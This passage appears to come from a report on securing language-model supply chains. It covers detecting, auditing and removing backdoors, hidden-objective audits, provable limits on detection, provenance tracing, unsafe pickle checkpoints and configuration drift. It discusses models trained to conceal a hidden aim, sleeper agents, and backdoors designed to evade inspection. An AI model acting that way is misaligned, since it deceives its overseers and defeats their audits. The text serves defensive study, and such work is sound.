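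The perfect scores came from fairly easy cases. Each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the evaluators had included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, however, scores fell only slightly. Detectors built for one image round also often did poorly on models from another.

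This helps explain why Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem even though four teams ranked the April 2024 test models perfectly. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, in which case there is no particular phrase to find. The programme also did not cover AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

### False alarms

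A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and one published model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of a million models, it would flag 900 backdoored models and 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. Many of TrojAI's test sets were about half backdoored models, and on those sets about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

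Clean models can also resemble backdoored ones. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may start to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans" and report that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme. An alarm of this kind alerts the retailer to a real weakness, but it is poor evidence against the supplier because nobody planted the flaw.

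### Microsoft's scanner

The retailer would rarely have a labelled set of similar models with which to adjust a detector. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that doesn't need one. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner has the model generate text, picks out passages that recur, and tests them as possible triggers. It ranks them by how they change the model's output and its attention, which is how strongly the model connects different parts of the text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

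Microsoft reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with an artificial backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%, by the same reasoning as for the retailer's tests.

The method works best on fixed phrases and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's central assumption on a model with a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered a single model with an unusual trigger, so it does not contradict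 Microsoft's results, but it suggests that some backdoors leave few traces in what a model generates.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Some TrojAI teams looked for backdoors in the weights without running the models. They calculated simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and trained a classifier on them to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This was fast and worked well on small models when the teams had enough examples for comparison. In large models, the changes a backdoor makes are tiny compared with the normal variation among the weights.

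A model's internal activity can be more informative. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. A **linear probe** uses these lists to tell two kinds of input apart. In the simplest version, researchers subtract the average h for normal inputs from the average h for inputs that trigger the backdoor, which gives a direction v. For a new input, the dot product v · h is high if the activity resembles that of the triggering inputs.

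The TrojAI evaluators trained such probes on 40 language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by about the fourth of 32 layers. But they had to know the trigger to train the probe, and the retailer does not know it.

Probes may be more useful as alarms while a model is in service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the probes were trained on general contrasts that did not involve the trigger. Nobody would have to find the trigger beforehand, because the alarm would go off when an attacker used it. However, the researchers built these models themselves, and the result may not carry over to other model families or kinds of backdoor.

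A **sparse autoencoder** breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a reference to past time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method on models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a planted trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not affect the switch, but removing certain others suppressed the switch.

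In a small TrojAI experiment, the evaluators used sparse autoencoders to compare a clean model with one that reacted to the word "playfully". Here too, they knew the trigger and could look for features that matched it. The two models' active features differed, but they also differed for harmless text, so the evaluators could not say they had found the backdoor.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

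A model may also pursue an unwanted aim in many situations, without any trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set up a game to test whether people could discover such an aim. They took the pretrained model behind Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. One such flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws. The model then also exploited others that were described only in the documents, and it concealed its aim when asked.

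Four teams then had three days to identify the hidden objective that the researchers had trained the model to have. The teams knew that it had one. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed. Four teams are too few for the 75% success rate to mean much, but the difference in access matters to the retailer because a downloaded checkpoint includes the weights but rarely the training data, which in this game contained the documents about the flaws.

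The game could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms, because the only model in it had a hidden objective. Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model on their own. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator was most successful with tools that generated varied prompts for the model being tested, and less successful with tools that examined the model's internals. Some tools that had done well in separate tests did not help the investigator find more. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted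 the behaviour. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the test cannot measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better tools may not detect every backdoor. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect method for all programs, but it doesn't settle whether a method could detect every backdoor an attacker might realistically plant. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this for some models.

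"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The paper's two main results differ in which models they cover and what the bank can see.

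The first result covers any model, but assumes the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The backdoor acts only when the small changes in an application form a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Even someone who has seen other people's altered applications cannot produce a new one.

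In the second result, the bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The firm follows the normal training procedure on the bank's data, but hides a pattern in the numbers that are supposed to be random. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard. For the other model, it is sparse principal component analysis, which is related to finding a fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

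The bank could prevent the second attack by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a mathematical proof that the firm had used them. But producing such a proof takes much more work than training the model.

The results do not show that today's language models contain backdoors, or that backdoors in them would be undetectable. The first result applies to language models in principle, but it guarantees secrecy only from people who cannot look inside the model, and the retailer can because it has the checkpoint. The second holds even against people who can look inside, but it covers only two kinds of model. Language models are much more complex than either, and their makers train every layer. It is an open question whether the proof can be extended to them.

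A more recent result shows a limit on what attackers can do if they only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The attacker labels examples according to this rule and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works, the training program has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor would not work.

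Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success in planting it and the defender's success in reconstructing it rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem. The theorem does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers. The retailer has none, and might get them only after an attack.

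### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if the retailer can't find a backdoor, it can try to remove one. Ordinary safety training may fail, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed, but other methods are more drastic. Selective amnesia, from one of the TrojAI teams, trains a classifier on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then reteaches the normal task with a small set of correct examples. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a language model's internal activity in ways that encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, without knowledge of the triggers.

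Removal can also damage the model, so TrojAI used a score called fidelity that combines the two effects:

fidelity = (a<sub>0</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>)/a<sub>0</sub> × c<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>0</sub>

Here a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are the model's scores on normal tasks. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

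The results for language models were poor. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after its repairs. Another entry reduced that rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

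Goldwasser and colleagues also examined adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This protects the client only if they know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved the stronger result that, for some tasks, a user can get correct answers from a backdoored model without detecting the backdoor or looking inside the model.

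For example, suppose a model should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 3 and keep only the last two digits. The right answer for 42 is 26, because 3 × 42 = 126, but a backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer for 42 alone. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the model about 59 (42 + 17) and 17. The model correctly gives 77 and 51. The difference, 26, is the right answer for 42, which the user never asked about. This fails only if the random number is 0 or 42, so the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

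The procedure works because a rule connects the right answers to one another. The 2025 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain mathematical functions, including linear and polynomial ones. Customer service has no such rule, so the right reply to a refund request can't be calculated from the replies to two random messages.

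## Tracing a model to its data and parent models

Searching a model cannot rule out hidden behaviour, so the retailer also has reason to ask where the model came from. If researchers report a backdoor in a published model next month, the retailer will want to know whether its assistant descends from that model. It may also need to know whose data was used in training and which licences apply. A model has no lockfile, the file that lists a program's packages and their versions, so the retailer depends on what each developer in the chain chose to write down.

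### The history of one model

Suppose the retailer finds a model called Helpdesk-Q4 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Its history is imaginary but ordinary. One developer merged two models, Talker and Shopper, into Blend. Another trained Blend on 200,000 answers written by a third model, Tutor, and called the result Pupil. A software company fine-tuned Pupil on its clients' conversations with customers and published it as Helpdesk. A volunteer then quantized Helpdesk to make Helpdesk-Q4, which runs on a cheaper computer.

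| Step | What the new model's page would normally record | What it would normally omit |
|---|---|---|
| Talker + Shopper → Blend | The names of both parents | Their exact versions, and often the proportions |
| Blend + Tutor's answers → Pupil | Blend, and perhaps the name of the dataset | Tutor |
| Pupil + conversations → Helpdesk | Pupil | The conversations, which are private |
| Helpdesk → Helpdesk-Q4 | Helpdesk | Everything before Helpdesk |

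Tutor is the easiest ancestor to miss because Hugging Face has labels for fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantized versions, but none that fits a teacher model. Readers will find Tutor only if somebody mentions it in the description of Pupil or of the dataset. This matters because experiments on subliminal learning showed that a teacher can pass on traits through answers that seem unrelated to those traits.

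The retailer also has to go from page to page, because each model's page usually lists only its immediate parent. Four links separate Helpdesk-Q4 from Talker. If publishers have an independent 70% chance of recording each link, the retailer has only a 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%, chance of being able to trace the whole path.

### How complete the records are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. About 67% had a model card, a document that is supposed to describe a model's purpose, training and limits. Models with a declared parent or child nearly always had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some families spanned nearly 40 generations. The study could follow only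 the relationships that publishers had declared.

Many publishers do not say which parent model theirs was built from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face named no parent. Some of those models must have been trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a missing record is lower. Hugging Face also does not check the parents that publishers do name.

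The text of a model's card sometimes helps identify its base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that collected every model name in the cards of 2,055 derived models whose base models were known. The right base model was among the names for 54.3% of them. For the rest, a reader with only the card's text would probably have needed another source to identify the base model.

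Records of training data are worse. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 39% listed any dataset, and 73% listed a licence. Every AIBOM still contained all the required fields, because those cover things like the document's serial number and format version. A customer who checked only that the document was valid would have accepted all of them. Even a filled-in dataset field may be incomplete, since the publisher of a fine-tuned model can list the fine-tuning data and leave out the base model's training data.

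Software can guess some of the missing details. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no stated licence. They trained classifiers on each model's labels and configuration file, which software needs to load the model. The classifiers predicted details such as the licence and whether somebody had fine-tuned, merged or quantized the model. With these predictions, the researchers could follow the methods used in 131,788 family lines, up from 31,795. But nobody has compared the predictions behind the extra lines with the models' real histories. And even if the retailer learned that somebody had probably fine-tuned Pupil, it still wouldn't know which conversations the company used.

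Existing records can also contradict each other. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of cases. For example, models derived from Google's Gemma often carry the Apache or MIT licence. Gemma's terms forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on a derived model to include the terms, whereas Apache and MIT contain no such conditions. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports a licensing risk or conflicting label for 55% of 908,449 models with declared relatives, and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports a conflict in 52% of the supply chains it covers. Both figures include missing licences, which is probably a large part of the reason they are so much higher than 15%. A changed licence does not prove a breach, because the publisher may have obtained permission.

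Whatever the legal position, the retailer cannot rely on the last label in the chain. Restrictive terms can also disappear when developers use a model in an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that this happened in 35.5% of the steps from a model to a software project that used it.

Application developers keep poor records of models too. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models for their main functions. More than half used several models, but only 21% documented them outside the code. The model names were scattered across source files, settings and instructions, often without a version. A typical line of code requests "bert-base-multilingual-cased" from Hugging Face, which returns whatever files have that name at the time. A developer can instead request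 an exact version, which ensures that the files stay the same but does not reveal their history.

### Why retraining does not settle the question

Suppose Helpdesk's makers published everything, including the data and training scripts. With an ordinary program, the retailer could repeat the build and compare hashes. But if it repeated Helpdesk's training, it would almost certainly get a different file, even if the record were completely accurate.

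Part of the reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps four significant digits would round 1,000.4 to 1,000, so adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice, one step at a time, would still give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem.

A graphics processor divides long sums among thousands of small units that work at the same time, and it may add their results in the order they finish, which can vary from run to run. The training software may also choose a different method for the same calculation. Either can introduce a tiny difference that slightly changes a weight, which changes the next step, and the two runs diverge over millions of steps.

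Cesarano and Monperrus point out that retraining a model and comparing hashes can't show whether an attacker broke into the training cluster and planted a backdoor. A clean second run will produce a different hash if the first run was compromised, but it would also produce a different hash if the first run was honest.

Developers can often get identical weights from a small training run if they force the calculations into a fixed order and use identical hardware and software, so calling training inherently non-reproducible goes slightly too far. Forcing a fixed order slows training, though, and is much harder with thousands of processors. The retailer would also need the original data and enough money to repeat the training.

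### Signatures and substitutes for a rebuild

A developer can sign a model much like a software package. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A recipient can then detect a swapped tokenizer as well as altered weights. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not prove how the signer trained the model or whether the stated parents are the real ones. If Helpdesk's makers sign their release, the signature does not cover the volunteer's quantized version, because quantization changes the weights.

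Several proposals try to provide evidence about the training itself. The simplest is a signed record of the process, like the SLSA and in-toto records for ordinary builds. It would list the hashes of the parent model, the data, the scripts and the finished model. The retailer could then check whether the files it received match the record. But, as with build records, the retailer would still have to trust whoever ran the training.

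Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that these formats cannot represent a model with several parents. That claim seems too strong, since a record of an ordinary build can already list many input files. Getting the records is a harder problem. Helpdesk's lineage involves at least four separate developers, and some may want to keep their data secret or avoid legal claims.

Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the operator of the cluster. Some processors can run a program in protected memory, hash it as it loads, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program also hashes its training data and the finished weights, the result is evidence that this program produced this model from this data. The retailer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection around the memory. It also has to know that the program and data are harmless, because secure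 hardware doesn't stop a poisoned training job from running. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody yet uses this method at the scale of the largest training runs.

They consider it more practical to check the steps of the process separately. Cleaning a dataset, converting a file and quantizing a model can often give exactly the same result each time, so an outsider can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training needs other evidence. The retailer could check Helpdesk-Q4 this way by downloading Helpdesk, quantizing it with the volunteer's tool and settings, and comparing the hashes. A match would show that the volunteer had added nothing, but it would not verify the three earlier steps.

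An outsider might also replay parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save checkpoints and record which data they used between one checkpoint and the next. A checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the saved one. Because each stretch is short, rounding differences have little time to grow.

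This check is more reliable when the checker repeats more stretches. If a developer falsified one stretch out of 1,000 and the checker replays 20 at random, the checker has only a 2% chance of replaying the false one. A developer can also cheat within the allowance for rounding, and some of the same researchers showed in 2023 that forging such records could take little computation. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for an allowance in small experiments. Their trainer recorded how it had rounded certain numbers, and a checker with a different graphics processor could then reproduce the weights exactly. Their largest model had 117 million weights, far fewer than a typical assistant. If the recorded data contains poisoned documents, an exact replay will reproduce the poisoned model and confirm that the record is correct.

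### Comparing weights

Unlike all these methods, a **provenance test** does not need the developer's cooperation, because it looks for signs in the finished models that one descends from another. Testers who have both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a child model's weights stay close to its parent's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a quantized copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 in a comparison with an unrelated model of the same shape.

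A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 looked unusual, but it did not settle the dispute.

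*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate how likely it is that two models resemble each other by chance. Each layer of a model contains many units, and their order is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, so unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 than unit 2 in an independently trained model. But fine-tuning a model keeps its units in the same order.

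To check whether two models share an origin, a tester measures their similarity unit by unit, then shuffles the order of one model's units 999 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order has only a one in 1,000 chance of giving the highest score, because each of the 1,000 orders is equally likely to do so. If the original does score highest, the tester has good evidence that the models share an origin. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models, the method identified every related pair.

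Someone hiding a copied model could defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the model's units and adjusting the connections so that its answers stay the same. Zhu and colleagues designed another version that first matches units by how they respond to the same text. Neither version shows which model came first. Two models fine-tuned from the same base also share an origin, although neither is the other's parent.

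Weights can even reveal the recipe of a merge. Suppose a tester looks at two weights in a base model and in three models derived from it:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 2.00 | none |
| Talker | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.10, 0 |
| Shopper | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0, 0.20 |
| Blend | 1.07 | 2.06 | 0.07, 0.06 |

Blend's change from the base is 70% of Talker's plus 30% of Shopper's, so its maker merged them in those proportions. The proportions would be very hard to estimate without subtracting the base, because the models' complete lists of weights are almost identical. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates proportions this way from about 500,000 sampled weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

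Training a model after a merge makes the merge harder to detect. The tool measures how much better two parents explain a model than one does, and reports a merge only if the improvement is at least 0.30 on a scale where an exact merge scores nearly 1. A merge scores around 0.4 after fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model with no second parent can score 0.25 by chance. Helpdesk went through two rounds of training after its merge, so its score might fall into the uncertain range.

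In its main test, the tool compared each of 15 public models with eight possible base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the eight, and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. By the same calculation as for the retailer's test messages, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%, which matters when a match may lead to an accusation of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir also built the tool they tested. They concede that a determined person could evade it, and that comparing weights cannot detect distillation, since a distilled model like Pupil learned from Tutor's answers but contains none of Tutor's weights.

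### Comparing answers

If a supplier offers a model only over the internet, testers have to work from its replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model's answers are closer to those of a possible parent than to those of unrelated models.

The retailer gives 1,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect model, to Talker, and to an unrelated model of similar quality, and records the next word each one produces. The suspect model's word matches Talker's on 620 sentences and the unrelated model's on 480. Many sentences are in both groups, because some have an obvious next word. The informative sentences are the 260 where the suspect model matches only Talker and the 120 where it matches only the unrelated model.

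If the suspect were no closer to Talker than to the unrelated model, each of these 380 sentences would be like a coin toss. Talker would be the closer match on about 190 of them, with a standard deviation of √(380 × ¼), or about 9.7. It was the closer match on 260, about seven standard deviations higher, and the probability of a total at least that high would be less than one in a billion. The retailer would repeat the comparison with several unrelated models and require stronger evidence the more comparisons it made, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

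Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models. About 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived really were, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. The largest model they tested had four billion weights, so the method may perform differently on the larger models behind most commercial assistants.

The result depends heavily on the choice of unrelated models. If Talker and the suspect are both excellent and the unrelated model is poor, the first two will often agree because they are both right. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also make more similar errors, which makes this problem worse. Distillation can also cause a false match, since Pupil may answer like Tutor without descending from Tutor's weights. If the retailer is worried about inherited traits, it may still want to know about that connection.

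Suppliers can also interfere with these tests by altering a service to recognise test questions or change its replies to them. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes another test based on answers, assumes that the supplier has not done this. The tester also needs the possible parent's probabilities for each next word, which are easy to get from an open model but often impossible to get from a closed one.

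People sometimes discover a hidden parent model without using statistics. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its programming tool. Cursor's announcement did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user soon noticed an internal model name that referred to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial arrangement.

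Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the finished model had gone into the base, and that the two performed very differently in tests. Even if that is true, the share of computing does not measure what a model inherits, because backdoors can survive further training. A customer who had read only the announcement would have had no reason to connect a flaw in Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2.

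### LAION-5B

Tracing also has to work forwards, from a faulty dataset or model to everything built from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion image links and captions. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled it from the web, and developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible.

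Nobody could produce a list of those models. Some developers had said that they used LAION-5B, but no record linked the dataset to every model trained on it, or those models to others derived from them. Searching Hugging Face would not have produced a complete list either. In Erfan and colleagues' later sample, 61% of the models had no dataset listed, and the entry for a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion might list only the new pictures used for fine-tuning.

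Searching for a model's descendants through declared parents also misses any whose publisher left the parent label blank. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used Hugging Face's labels to look for models derived from 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 419 fine-tuned descendants, but the real number is probably higher because of these blank labels.

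LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. The new version does not change models already trained on the old one. The same week Re-LAION-5B came out, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the best-known of those models, from its Hugging Face page. By then people had been copying, fine-tuning and merging it for almost two years, and their versions stayed online.

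## Files, settings and services around a model that change its behaviour

Even if the retailer has traced its model's ancestry and recorded the checkpoint's hash, its assistant can start answering differently, because its replies also depend on other files, settings and services. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore count prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and even human operators as parts of a language model system. None of the changes below alters the model's name.

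| Part | Change | Possible effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| File loading | An engineer opens a checkpoint in a format that can contain code | The code copies the retailer's passwords |
| Tokenizer | The server loads the tokenizer of another release | The same words become different numbers, and the model reads a garbled question |
| Prompt template | Somebody adds "answer in at most 20 words" | Replies leave out the exceptions to the returns policy |
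| Adapter | The server starts without it | The model answers as if it had never seen the retailer's conversations |
| Quantization | An engineer stores the weights at lower precision | A borderline question gets "no" instead of "yes" |
| Compiler, which translates the model's operations for a particular chip | A new version does some sums at another precision | The likeliest next word sometimes drops out |
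| Serving software | A new rule sends some requests to differently configured servers | Some customers get worse answers and others notice nothing |
| Retrieval index | Nobody rebuilds it after replacing the embedding model | A question about returns brings up the delivery terms |
| Filter | Somebody tightens a rule about weapons | The filter blocks questions about returning a kitchen knife |
| External tool | The courier's tracking service changes its date format | The assistant reads 3 April as 4 March and refuses a valid return |

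Quantization can reverse a model's answer. Suppose a model scores "yes" by adding three weights of 0.34 and "no" by adding two weights of 0.50. It answers "yes", by 1.02 to 1.00. If an engineer rounds every weight to one decimal place, the scores become 0.9 and 1.0, and the model answers "no". If the three weights were 0.54 instead, the model would answer "yes" both before and after rounding.

Real quantization methods choose their rounding more carefully, so most answers stay the same. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the damage appears mainly in precise numerical reasoning and in cases near a decision boundary. A test of easy questions could therefore miss it. In a long reply, one changed word can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each word based on the ones before it.

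### Model files that can run code

A checkpoint consists mostly of numbers, but opening one can be dangerous if it was saved with **pickle**, Python's standard format for saving objects. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adopted pickle for its checkpoints. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call a function that starts another program. Malicious code can therefore run before the model is used. In February 2024 researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that carried such code, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

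Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, has no place for instructions for the loader to run. The file starts with a list of the tables of weights, giving each table's name, dimensions, number format and position in the file. The rest is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory without calling any function named in the file. This protects the computer that loads the model, unless the loader has a bug. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor is also stored as numbers.

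PyTorch also has a setting, weights_only, that makes its pickle loader accept only numbers and a few simple kinds of object. It has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so the same line of code can be dangerous with an old version of PyTorch and much safer with a new one.

Choosing safetensors does not help if the programmer also runs code from the model's page. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, downloads and runs Python code from that page when the trust_remote_code setting is on. Some models need this setting because the library does not yet support their design.

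### Flagged models in public projects

Nguyen and colleagues looked for descendants of the 16,977 flagged models and also investigated how often developers use the models themselves. The flags come from a database run by the security company Protect AI. Each one means that by January 2026 an automated scan had reported at least one of three problems: the file may contain code that runs on loading, the model's structure may contain a backdoor, or the model may perform unsafe operations while running. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and the study gives no count of models shown to be malicious. The flagged model with the most references in public code is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

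The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories produced software packages, 185 in total, most of which were container images. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public web applications referred to a flagged model.

One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 of the web applications. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

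A source file can name a model that the program never loads, and the name alone does not prove that an attack has taken place. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined 1,156 Python files in more detail, leaving out test code, and used software to find recurring patterns in the code around the names. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others first stored it in a variable, passed it through a function of their own, or put it inside an "if" statement. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. The "if" statements only handled practical matters, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on disk.

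This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, but some developers may still make them. The software returned only the most frequent patterns for each machine-learning framework, so it would have missed a check that few developers write. A company may also inspect models before its programs can access them, for example by keeping its own store of approved files.

The team then looked for code that loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem, and found 553 cases. In 533 of them, the problem was code hidden in the model file. Of those, 272 used loading functions that have no protective setting, and 261 used functions that have one, but the programmer had left it out or switched it off. Some of the 261 may be safe, because leaving out PyTorch's protective setting, weights_only, does no harm in recent versions. In 48 places, programmers had explicitly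 allowed a flagged model's page to supply code.

Many frameworks end up calling the same few Hugging Face download functions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings in those functions, since most developers will never look up a model in a security database.

### Undeclared couplings

The assistant can also go wrong when every file is harmless, because of the undeclared couplings that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. One of these is between the retrieval index and its embedding model. Suppose an engineer replaces the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index. To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding here has only two numbers.

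| Text | Old embedding model | New embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about returns | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Passage about delivery | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "How long do I have to send this back?" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |

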